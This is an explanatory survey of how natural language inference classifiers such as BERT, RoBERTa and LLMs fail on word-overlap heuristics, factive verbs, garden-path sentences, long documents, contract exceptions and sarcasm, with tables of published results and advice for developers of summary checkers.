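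*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests the two explanations. If BERT already represents the grammar, training it on a few examples of one construction should also improve how it handles others. If it doesn't, it will need many examples of each construction.

They took hypotheses from MNLI and swapped the subject and object to make new non-entailed pairs. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They did not try to keep the sentences natural, and some labels are doubtful, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller usually met the buyer too. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each set.

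| Pairs that break a rule | BERT trained on MNLI | With swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 28% | 73% |
| Those with a relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% | 83% |
| Those with a prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 41% | 89% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" | 2% | 50% |

BERT got 53% of the swapped pairs in HANS right with 101 added training pairs, and all of them right with 405, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Randomly shuffling the words of the sentences, as a control, didn't help.

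The added pairs demonstrated only the swap of subject and object, yet BERT also improved on the HANS templates with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, so it had probably already learned the relevant grammar. Passives were again the exception, as BERT got only 13% of the misleading ones right even with the 1,215 swapped pairs, and 1% when passive sentences were added instead. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT lacks the relevant knowledge of passives and would need many more examples. The swapped pairs also made BERT less accurate on overlap pairs that are entailments, so part of the gain came from predicting non-entailment more often.

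Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested BERT for word-overlap bias before any NLI training. They put the premise and hypothesis into a sentence with a gap and had BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". BERT got 57.5% of the HANS entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments right, so it showed little preference for either label. After training on just 32 MNLI examples, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. Choosing training examples with balanced amounts of overlap reduced the bias only a little, and the results varied widely between runs.

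This fits the view that the shortcut comes from NLI training. But untrained BERT scored only 42% on MNLI, and a model that does the task so poorly has little opportunity to show a bias.

Giving a model the grammar directly isn't enough either. SPINN had the sentence trees and still got no more than 11% right on any of the three groups of pairs that break a rule. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), classifiers trained on graphs of who did what to whom, in place of the text, leaned towards entailment even more than text classifiers do. The paper suggests this is because "The scientist advised the judge" and "The judge advised the scientist" produce graphs with nearly all the same parts, which a model can count just as it would count shared words.

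### The opposite error when few words match

A model that takes high overlap as a sign of entailment may also take low overlap as a sign against it. Rajaee and colleagues checked this with BERT and RoBERTa, both in their base size and trained on MNLI. They sorted SNLI's pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

| Words shared with the premise | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments | RoBERTa, entailments | RoBERTa, non-entailments |
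|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The bias that HANS tests, toward predicting entailment when words overlap, is strong only when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. One new word usually removes it, as when the premise mentions two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis mentions two women. The opposite bias, toward predicting non-entailment when few words match, is weaker but occurs over a much wider range of overlap. BERT missed almost half of the entailments in which fewer than a fifth of the words match. In one such pair, the premise says that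 young people sit at a table playing poker, and the hypothesis says that "youthful human beings" are gathered around "a flat surface" for a card game.

Some of that drop may occur because the examples are harder, since a model has to know more to connect "table" with "flat surface" than to match "table" with "table". Rajaee and colleagues also note that some SNLI examples are noisy, especially in the rarer groups. Still, the same pattern appeared in the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, where extra words in the hypothesis pushed models towards neutral.

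The two errors would lead a summary checker to favour summaries that copy the source over those that rephrase it. Suppose the source reads "The bank that sued the insurer lost the case." A classifier with the first bias will accept the summary sentence "The insurer lost the case", which is false but uses only words from the source. A classifier with the second bias may flag "Judges rejected the lender's claim", a fair paraphrase that shares almost no words with the source.

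### Training methods that work against the shortcut

Several methods try to remove the overlap rule without adding HANS-like pairs. Rajaee and colleagues compared three of them:

- Training for 20 rounds instead of three.
- Giving the model extra training on about 66,000 "forgettable" pairs, which a simple word-averaging model had never learned, or had learned and then forgotten.
- Product of experts, which trains the main model together with a weak model that picks up mostly shortcuts.

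In the last method, the training program combines the weak model's probabilities $p_w$ with the main model's $p_m$:

$$y = \text{softmax}(\log p_w + \log p_m)$$

With two labels, this means multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if all the words match and the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9. If entailment is the correct label, the error is already small, so training hardly changes the main model. If it is wrong, the error is large, and the main model has to learn what the weak one missed.

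| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| | 20 rounds | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% |
| | Forgettable pairs | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
| | Product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| | 20 rounds | 86.9% | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| | Forgettable pairs | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
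| | Product of experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

The last two methods made the models more even-handed, but the models then missed some entailments and lost some accuracy on MNLI. None of the three methods reduced the opposite bias at low overlap. A developer who reports only a better HANS score may therefore have reduced only the bias at high overlap.

Rajaee and colleagues also removed the 782 forgettable pairs most like those in HANS, the non-entailments in which every word matches. BERT's score on the HANS non-entailments fell only from 55.9% to 50.3%. Most of the improvement must have come from other difficult pairs, and it isn't clear how those pairs teach a model to rely less on matching words.

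### HANS scores since 2019

| Work | Model | Overall HANS score |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues (2019) | BERT-base, trained on MNLI | about 55% |
| Rajaee and colleagues (2022) | BERT-base, trained on MNLI | 63.9% |
| | RoBERTa-base, trained on MNLI | 73.3% |
| *UNMASK* (2026) | BERT-base, trained on MNLI | 52.4% |
| | RoBERTa-base, trained on MNLI | 74.5% |
| Kumon and Yanaka (2026) | Gemma 3 1B, with solved examples in the prompt | 52.3% |

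BERT's HANS score depends heavily on the training run. The same network trained on the same data scored anywhere from 52% to 64%. For the overlap pairs, Min and colleagues report a baseline of 28% from 100 runs, compared with 16% in the original study. One trained model's HANS score is therefore a loose guide to how the same network would score if trained again.

RoBERTa is clearly better than BERT but gets only about half of the non-entailments right. With the best method *UNMASK* tried, a refined product of experts, RoBERTa reached about 78.6% and BERT 65.0%, both far below the linguists' 97%. Among these classifiers, only those trained on pairs from the HANS templates came close to a perfect score. The DeBERTa classifiers in many of the 2026 tools may well do better than RoBERTa, but to find out, a developer would have to run HANS on them and score the entailments and non-entailments separately.

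Larger models can still have this problem, and HANS remains in use for testing them. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to check whether a Llama 2 7B classifier trained on MNLI relies on the overlap rules. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models through prompts. The models did poorly when the prompt had no solved examples and much better when it had a few.

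The smallest models did poorly even when given examples. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, measured 52.3% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, about what a program that always answers "entailment" would get. They had identified a handful of attention heads that help a model connect a word like "who" with the verb it belongs to, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked." Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised the HANS score to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered the score to 51.6%. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the heads carry grammatical information that the model underuses, but they are small.

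## Long sentences, embedded clauses and long premises

HANS sentences are short, and a developer might expect more trouble with the longer sentences in reports, contracts and news articles. Such texts can be complex in several ways, each leading to different errors. A sentence may mention a claim without asserting it, or its grammar may be hard to parse. A document may also consist of simple sentences but be too long for the classifier to process in full.

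### Claims that a sentence mentions without asserting

"Nina realised that the shop was closed" entails that the shop was closed. "Nina thought that the shop was closed" doesn't settle whether it was, and "Nina pretended that the shop was closed" suggests that it was open. Only the verb differs, so a model has to use it to choose the right label. Linguists call verbs like "realise" and "know" factive, because a speaker who uses them takes the clause that follows to be true. "Think", "hope" and "claim" are non-factive. A summary that shortens "the minister claimed that the bridge was safe" to "the bridge was safe" presents a claim as a fact, and a summary checker should catch this error.

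Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested whether LLMs can tell contexts that keep an entailment from contexts that cancel it. They made 100 very easy entailments by replacing a noun phrase with a word like "someone". For example, "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy" entails "Someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy." They put each premise into 23 contexts that keep the entailment, such as "We are happy that ...", and 23 non-factive contexts that cancel it, such as "I hope ...". The prompt asked whether the second text was true, false or neutral, given the first. The table shows how often each model, and a group of crowd workers, chose entailment.

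| Premise | Correct answer | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | Entailment | 100% | 39% | 53% | 100% | 31% |
| After "We are happy that" and similar | Entailment | 100% | 65% | 72% | 100% | 32% |
| After "I hope" and similar | Neutral | 0% | 51% | 57% | 97% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT chose entailment more often in both contexts, as if any introductory clause made the rest more certain. GPT-4 made no errors except when the context cancelled the entailment, where it was almost always wrong. It did better on another set, in which the premise mentions "blue and purple pansies" and the hypothesis mentions only "pansies". On that set, its share of entailment answers fell from 70% to 44% in non-factive contexts, but it should have fallen to zero.

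GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT chose entailment more often when the premise had an introductory clause, even though the clause makes the premise less similar to the hypothesis. Word overlap therefore doesn't explain these errors.

A few of the wrong answers are defensible, although the crowd workers nearly always chose neutral. If somebody says "I think she planted pansies", she probably did, and NLI counts a very probable conclusion as an entailment. That argument doesn't work for "I hope". The models made similar mistakes with adverbs. Given a premise that people were "allegedly" living in a house, or similar ones with "supposedly" or "possibly", ChatGPT concluded that the claim was true in 80% of cases and GPT-4 in 61%.

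Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step made it choose neutral more often in both kinds of context, so it did better on the non-factive pairs and worse on the factive ones. All these models date from 2022 or 2023, and Basmov and colleagues ran each test once, mostly with a single prompt.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) suggests that the wording around a claim still matters, though it did not test entailment. In the study, a user tells the model "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Ten models answered 1,000 such questions in each of 18 phrasings, including "I was told" and "I seriously doubt". With some verbs, accuracy was up to 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with others it was up to 14 points lower.

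Correct labels don't prove that a model has handled the embedded clause. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, found that RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers mostly agreed with human readers on "if" sentences and belief clauses, but relied on surface patterns to do so.

### Sentences that mislead the reader midway

In the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "ran". *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tests people and 31 LLMs with the same questions about four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures.

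Each participant read one sentence, shown word by word at two per second, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. The LLMs saw the whole sentence and a few solved examples with easier grammar. GPT-5 always does some reasoning, so the researchers compared its low and high reasoning settings. The first four rows are the garden-path sentences.

| Sentence | Question and correct answer | People | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
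|---|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| "The complex houses married soldiers" | Are there complex houses? No | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off" | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 30% | 45% | 92% |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime" | Did the chef hire someone? No | 42% | 65% | 94% |
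| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 37% | 100% | 99% |

With little reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the others. Amouyal and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that nested clauses mainly strain memory, which LLMs have plenty of, while a garden-path sentence requires the reader to drop a first interpretation. More reasoning removed most of GPT-5's difficulty but made some small models worse, including Qwen 0.6B, which lost 26 points on average.

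The low human scores partly reflect the procedure, since participants could not reread the sentence and a late answer counted as wrong. Some of the questions are also doubtful. Only 19% of people who read the easy-to-parse version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", answered that the man did not hunt the deer. Most people probably assumed that he was hunting the deer. The sentence leaves open what he hunted, so the correct NLI label is neutral, and a "yes" doesn't have to come from a grammatical mistake.

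The last row is more directly relevant to NLI because it has the same trap as the HANS pair about the secretary who admired the senator, where BERT was right 1% of the time. GPT-5 avoided the trap nearly every time, while Gemma 3 1B scored 41%.

### Nested clauses about unlikely events

GPT-5's 98% on the doubly nested sentence is for a question about the innermost clause, where "the student" is right next to "liked". Matching "the man" with "sat" is harder. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked about every noun in 360 such sentences, with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences describe ordinary events, and the other half have the same grammar but pair each noun with another noun's verb, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted." A model that works out the grammar should do equally well on both halves.

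These are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the simplest questions, such as who startled the dog:

| Nested clauses | Ordinary events | Unlikely events | Ordinary events, with reasoning | Unlikely events, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Without reasoning, the model seems to have relied more on what usually happens as the sentences got harder. Across all questions, the three models' average accuracy without reasoning fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The averages include odd questions about causes and consequences, which Claude got right only about half the time even with one clause.

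People rarely write sentences with six nested clauses, so these scores don't predict error rates on real text. The result for three clauses is more worrying, because accuracy matters most in fact-checking when a sentence describes something unexpected.

### Documents longer than the classifier can read

The average premise has 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) in SNLI and 28 in MNLI, according to *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A summary checker may give a classifier trained on these datasets a news article of 700 tokens.

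Classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa usually accept at most 512 tokens, including the hypothesis and the separators. If the input is longer, the program typically cuts off the end of the premise and classifies the rest. The user still gets three probabilities and can't tell from them that text is missing. If the cut removes the only sentence that supports a claim, the correct label for the remaining text is neutral, so a tool that checks for entailment will flag a true claim as invented. If the cut removes a sentence that contradicts the claim, a tool that checks for contradictions will miss that conflict.

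How much truncation matters depends on the text. News articles usually put the main facts first, and on DocNLI, a collection of mostly news documents, an earlier study found that a model with truncated input beat one that could read much longer texts. Schuster and colleagues found that their own classifier, trained on five sentence-pair datasets, did well on premises far longer than its training examples when the hypothesis was short, but its accuracy fell sharply near the 512-token limit. On DocNLI premises above that limit, its F1 score was 0.21 when it received the document in one piece and 0.41 when it judged each sentence separately.

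### Splitting the document into sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, applied the same idea to summary checking. In their example, a classifier gave a four-sentence document and its three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document doesn't support the last sentence of the summary. They then ran the classifier on all twelve combinations of one document sentence and one summary sentence. Their simpler method keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

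$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the entailment probability with document sentence $i$ as the premise and summary sentence $j$ as the hypothesis, and $N$ is the number of summary sentences. The highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 shows which sentence has no support.

Laban and colleagues tested this on six datasets of machine-written news summaries that people had checked against the articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. They compared a classifier trained on MNLI with one also trained on VitaminC, a dataset of claims and evidence from Wikipedia.

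| Premise | Hypothesis | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole document | One summary sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| One document sentence | Whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| One document sentence | One summary sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Two document sentences | One summary sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Splitting both texts improved the MNLI classifier from little better than guessing to usable. It changed almost nothing for the other classifier, so document length alone can't have caused the MNLI classifier's poor result. A developer with an MNLI classifier should split the documents, but could gain as much by choosing a classifier trained on more varied data. A second method, which uses 10,000 artificial examples to learn how to combine the scores, raised the best results to 73.5% and 74.7%, which still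 left about a quarter of the judgments wrong.

Splitting also introduces errors. If a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the document, no single document sentence entails it. A document sentence such as "She resigned the next day" is unclear without the sentence that names her. Averaging the sentence scores can also hide an invented sentence, which lowers the score of a ten-sentence summary by only about a tenth. Schuster and colleagues used the lowest sentence score instead, which worked better on four of the six datasets, but the overall gain was only 0.2 points.

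### Exceptions in contracts

Contracts are harder than news because a later clause can reverse an earlier one. For *ContractNLI* (2021), Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and labelled each against 17 fixed hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." The average agreement has 2,254 tokens, and 86% exceed 512. Truncating at 512 tokens would discard more than three quarters of the average agreement.

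Koreeda and Manning therefore trained a model that reads overlapping windows of the contract, picks out relevant passages and combines the labels. With BERT-large, its F1 score was 0.83 for entailment but only 0.36 for contradiction, which is much rarer in the data. They also ran a test that left out neutral cases and gave the model exactly the passages that decide the answer. Its F1 score for contradiction rose from 0.49 to 0.62, so finding the right passage was only part of the difficulty.

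Accuracy also fell when a rule in a contract had an exception. A contract may forbid sharing information with "any person or entity, except its employees", which permits sharing it with employees. For hypotheses that such exceptions can affect, Koreeda and Manning measured accuracy on the rarer of the two labels. It was 77% without an exception and 40% when the exception was in the same passage as the rule. When the exception was elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away, accuracy was 0%, though this figure rests on very few cases.

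Sentence splitting works badly when an exception is far from the rule it qualifies, because a prohibition read without its exception does contradict "Employees may see the information". Schuster and colleagues tried a partial remedy. Their classifier scores every sentence, then scores a new premise made by joining the five most entailing and the five most contradicting sentences. Without any training on contracts, this raised the F1 score for contradiction from 0.26 to 0.40. The method can help only if the exception is among those ten sentences.

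### Failures on the plainest sentences

Short sentences with simple grammar don't guarantee correct labels. In *Simple but Challenging*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a test called Simple Pair from sentences like "The apple is expensive" and "The professor saw the dog". Every pair is meant to be neutral, so accuracy is the share of pairs a model labels neutral. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes, on either MNLI or SNLI. None scored above 28.3% on the single sentences, which is below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three labels.

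Most of the errors were false contradictions. The models labeled "The apple is expensive" as contradicting "The banana is expensive", and "The professor saw the dog" as contradicting "The student saw the dog". The likely cause is SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event, which the models applied even when the sentences were about different fruit or different people.

The convention doesn't account for the mistakes on pairs whose premise joins two clauses with "and". BERT and RoBERTa labelled "The apple is sweet" as entailed by "The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet", matching the words but attaching the adjective to the wrong noun. DeBERTa more often labelled them contradictions. No model scored above 35.4% on these pairs.

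Luo and colleagues then added 6,000 examples of this kind to the training data, about 1% to 1.5% of its size, split equally among the three labels. Accuracy on Simple Pair rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy on MNLI and SNLI stayed high. To check that the models had not just memorised the templates, the team also tested them on randomly paired MNLI and SNLI sentences, which should almost always be neutral. Before the extra training, every model mislabelled at least 32% of these pairs. Afterwards, most did better, but a few of the smaller ones did worse. A developer can easily run the same check by pairing random sentences from the documents the tool will process and counting how many pairs the classifier labels as contradictions.

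## Sarcasm and irony

In the examples so far, the writers meant their sentences literally. People on social media often don't. One tweet calls the British politician Ed Davey "such a passionate, inspiring speaker", and its author added a hashtag to show that the praise was ironic. With this tweet as the premise, the right label depends on whether the literal reading or the intended meaning counts as what the author said:

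| Hypothesis | Label for the literal reading | Label for the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Ed Davey is an inspiring speaker" | Entailment | Contradiction |
| "Ed Davey is a boring speaker" | Contradiction | Entailment |

The label definitions don't settle which column is right, just as they don't for "Lovely weather" said by somebody soaked by the rain. Rewording the hypothesis as "The author finds Ed Davey boring" makes it clearer that the intended meaning counts, but the classifier still has to detect the irony.

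If the same author writes a week later that Davey's speeches are dull, a tool that reads both posts literally will report a contradiction, although the author's opinion hasn't changed.

### What readers take an ironic tweet to mean

The Davey tweet is one of 1,000 that Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019) collected for *Interpreting Verbal Irony* using the hashtags #irony, #sarcastic and #sarcasm. They treat irony and sarcasm as the same thing because they could not assume that Twitter users tell them apart. Five crowd workers wrote down what they thought the author of each tweet meant. One wrote that Davey is "a boring, uninspiring speaker" and another that he is "not a passionate, inspiring speaker". Other workers then checked these interpretations, leaving 4,762 usable pairs of a tweet and its intended meaning.

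In a sample of 500 pairs, 42% of the interpretations replaced a word with its opposite, such as "love" with "hate", and 28% negated the statement. Only 3% needed a longer inference. In one of these, the writer reports making 174 dollars in a month and announces plans to buy a yacht, which the worker interpreted as "I am so poor."

Two common ways to reverse a sarcastic remark, using an antonym and adding "not", don't always give the same meaning. Somebody who sarcastically calls a result "encouraging" may mean that it is discouraging or only that it is not very encouraging. With the second meaning, the right label for the hypothesis "The result is discouraging" is neutral. Some ironic remarks have no useful opposite. Ghosh and colleagues mention a parent who politely asks somebody to "be just a little louder" because the baby isn't trying to sleep. The parent wants quiet, but reversing the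 request word by word doesn't produce a sensible statement. So a tool can't always get the intended label by swapping entailment and contradiction.

Irony is also often hard to spot from the words alone. In 38.7% of the tweets, the text contains both the positive words and the bad situation they describe, as in a tweet that calls photos of someone with dead animals "so flattering". In the other 61.3%, the reader has to infer one of the two, as in "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)". Without the wink, only a reader who knows about driving in Detroit would suspect irony.

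### A high score that a constant answer matches

*Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) turned these pairs into an NLI test, with the ironic tweet as the premise and the worker's interpretation as the hypothesis. The correct label for every pair is "not entailed", so the test treats the literal reading of the tweet as the right one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built a second test from an older collection. Its writers could leave a tweet unchanged if its irony was unclear, so some of the pairs are entailments. The researchers labelled 2,000 pairs by hand and found 133 entailments and 1,867 non-entailments.

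A third test measures whether a model detects irony. Its premises have the form "[Name] tweeted that [tweet]", and the hypothesis is always "[Name] was ironic". Of the 4,601 pairs, 2,212 are entailments.

All three models had trained on MNLI. The last row shows the score of a program that always answers "not entailed".

| Model | First set of interpretations | Second set of interpretations | Was the author ironic? |
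|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 86.4% | 71.5% | 61.7% |
| InferSent, a recurrent network | 71.6% | 68.8% | 11.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.8% | 93.4% | 52.8% |
| Always "not entailed" | 100% | 93.4% | 51.9% |

A program that ignores the text beats RoBERTa's 94.8% on the first set and matches its 93.4% on the second. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that most of the hypotheses contain an antonym or a negation, and that cue alone may be enough for RoBERTa to reject them. A classifier that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction would also do well on these sets.

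RoBERTa answered "entailment" for about 250 pairs in the first set, all of which count as errors. Across the two sets, its errors were mostly of a few kinds:

- rhetorical questions, such as one asking whether it's nice to have final exams on a birthday, paired with a statement that the author does not like it
- inferences, such as the yacht tweet paired with "I don't make much money"
- wishes, such as a tweet saying "glad you related the news" paired with a wish that the author had heard sooner

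In each of these pairs, the hypothesis is what the author meant, so "entailment" is the right answer if the intended meaning counts. In one, the author has to read some 70 pages that day and adds the hashtag #great, and the hypothesis repeats the task and says "This is bad." RoBERTa chose entailment, and the author would probably agree, but the test marks it wrong. The label for the yacht tweet is doubtful even on the literal reading, since somebody who made 174 dollars in a month doesn't make much money.

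RoBERTa may have chosen entailment for these tweets without noticing the irony, because the hypotheses describe the same situation as the tweets and contain no obvious antonym. The third test is better evidence, and RoBERTa scored only 0.9 points higher on it than the constant answer. InferSent was right only 11.7% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentence pattern may be too different from MNLI's sentences. A developer can't turn an MNLI classifier into a sarcasm detector just by writing "The author was ironic" as the hypothesis.

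### How FLUTE made its sarcastic sentences

A partly overlapping team, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), in *FLUTE*, tried to build a harder test. They wanted to avoid the obvious antonyms and negations that crowd workers tend to use when they put a sarcastic sentence into plain words. So they worked in the other direction, from plain sentences to sarcastic ones:

1. They took literal sentences about bad experiences from a collection of conversations, each with a label for the speaker's emotion, such as anger or embarrassment.
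2. GPT-3 rewrote each sentence to include the emotion, and three experts checked the result.
3. Two crowd workers each made the smallest change that would turn the rewritten sentence into a sarcastic one.
4. Three experts checked the sarcastic sentences and edited a quarter of them.

In one FLUTE example, the premise is the original sentence, which says that the speaker's neighbors are always arguing in the shared hallway. GPT-3's version, the first hypothesis, says that it is "so annoying" to have to hear them argue, and FLUTE labels it an entailment. A worker made the second hypothesis sarcastic by changing "annoying" to "pleasant", and FLUTE labels it a contradiction.

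Each pair also has a written explanation of its label. The explanation for the sarcastic sentence is that arguing neighbors are disruptive, so calling the noise pleasant isn't accurate. The label therefore depends on the literal reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues define sarcasm as the opposite of the literal meaning, so the sarcastic sentences alone would have produced only contradictions, and they added GPT-3's versions to provide some entailments. But nobody who makes this remark about the neighbors enjoys the noise, so if the intended meaning counts, the premise supports the "pleasant" sentence just as well as the "annoying" one.

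FLUTE also covers similes, metaphors and idioms, which it labels by their intended meaning. For example, a premise saying that a hall was hot and moist entails that it was "like a steam sauna", and "grasping at straws" counts as making a desperate attempt. A model trained on the whole dataset must therefore interpret these figures of speech by their intended meaning but sarcasm by its literal words.

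### What a model learned from FLUTE

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained two copies of T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to label sentence pairs and explain each label. They trained one on 366,603 non-neutral SNLI pairs with explanations and the other on 7,035 FLUTE pairs. They then tested both on 750 pairs from the sarcasm part of FLUTE.

The team automatically scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to FLUTE's own explanation. They also asked crowd workers whether the explanations for 50 of the sarcasm pairs justified the label.

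| Result on the sarcasm pairs | Trained on SNLI | Trained on FLUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 60.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct label and an explanation scoring above 50 | 15.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct label and an explanation scoring above 60 | 2.4% | 56.2% |
| Explanations that the workers fully accepted | 14.7% | 75.3% |

Contradictions make up two thirds of FLUTE's sarcasm data (2,678 of 4,017 pairs), so a program that always answers "contradiction" would get about 67% of the labels right, more than the model trained on SNLI. The model trained on FLUTE clearly beat this baseline, so it had learned something about these sentences.

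The SNLI model's explanations were often poor even when the label was right. One premise says that no one came to the speaker's wedding, and the sarcastic hypothesis calls this "no big deal". The model gave the correct label, "contradiction", but its explanation was "No one is same as No big deal". Automatic similarity scores can underrate a good explanation that is worded differently, but the workers' ratings also put the SNLI model far behind.

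It is less clear what the FLUTE model had learned. Every premise describes something bad, and the workers usually made a sentence sarcastic by adding a positive word. A model could get most of the labels right by labeling any hypothesis that contains praise a contradiction. It might not need the premise, since few people would sincerely say it's pleasant to have to hear the neighbors argue.

Results on the other parts of FLUTE also suggest that the model learned a labelling convention specific to sarcasm. Training on FLUTE instead of SNLI raised label accuracy by 31 points for sarcasm but by less than 2 points for similes. It lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for metaphors and 5.6 points for idioms.

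### When a correct label misreports the author

A housing company might use an NLI classifier to count the tenants who complain about noise, with each tenant's comment as the premise and "The tenant is bothered by the noise" as the hypothesis. If a tenant sarcastically writes that it is pleasant to hear the neighbors argue all the time, a classifier that follows FLUTE's convention for sarcasm will choose contradiction, and the company will count an angry tenant as satisfied. A higher score on FLUTE wouldn't help, because the literal reading counts as correct there.

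Summary checkers have the same problem. If an LLM summarizes the comment as "The tenant enjoys hearing the neighbors", a classifier that reads the comment literally will label the summary as entailed and miss the error. It might also label the accurate summary, "The tenant is annoyed", as a contradiction.

The literal reading is useful when a tool has to check exactly what a text states, as with a contract. For opinions in reviews, survey comments or tweets, the intended meaning is nearly always the one that matters. A developer could try to recover the intended meaning by detecting sarcastic comments and then swapping their labels. Even where swapping gives the intended label, this method works only if the detector makes few mistakes.

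### How well LLMs detect sarcasm

Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested LLMs with different amounts of context. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) gave them only the text of a forum post or tweet. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) used comments from Reddit's politics forum along with the preceding thread. *CFMS* (2026) combined text with images, and *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) used television scenes with text, sound and video.

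The table compares LLMs that had no training on the task with models that did. The last row gives F1 scores averaged over sarcastic and sincere remarks, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Work | Context | LLM without training on the task | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and Mizuno | None | GPT-4.1-mini: 70% to 77% on three datasets | BERT: 66% to 79% |
| Gole and Miranskyy | Reddit thread | GPT-4: 70% | Llama 2 13B: 83% |
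| *CFMS* | Image | GPT-4o: 77% in Chinese, 79% in English; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 77% and 72% | Not compared here |
| *SarcasmReasoner* | Dialogue, sound and video | Qwen3-Omni-30B: 0.63 | Support vector machine: 0.70 |

The rows come from different datasets, so they don't show which kind of context helps most. But none of the untrained LLMs reached 80%, and they didn't consistently beat much smaller models trained on the task.

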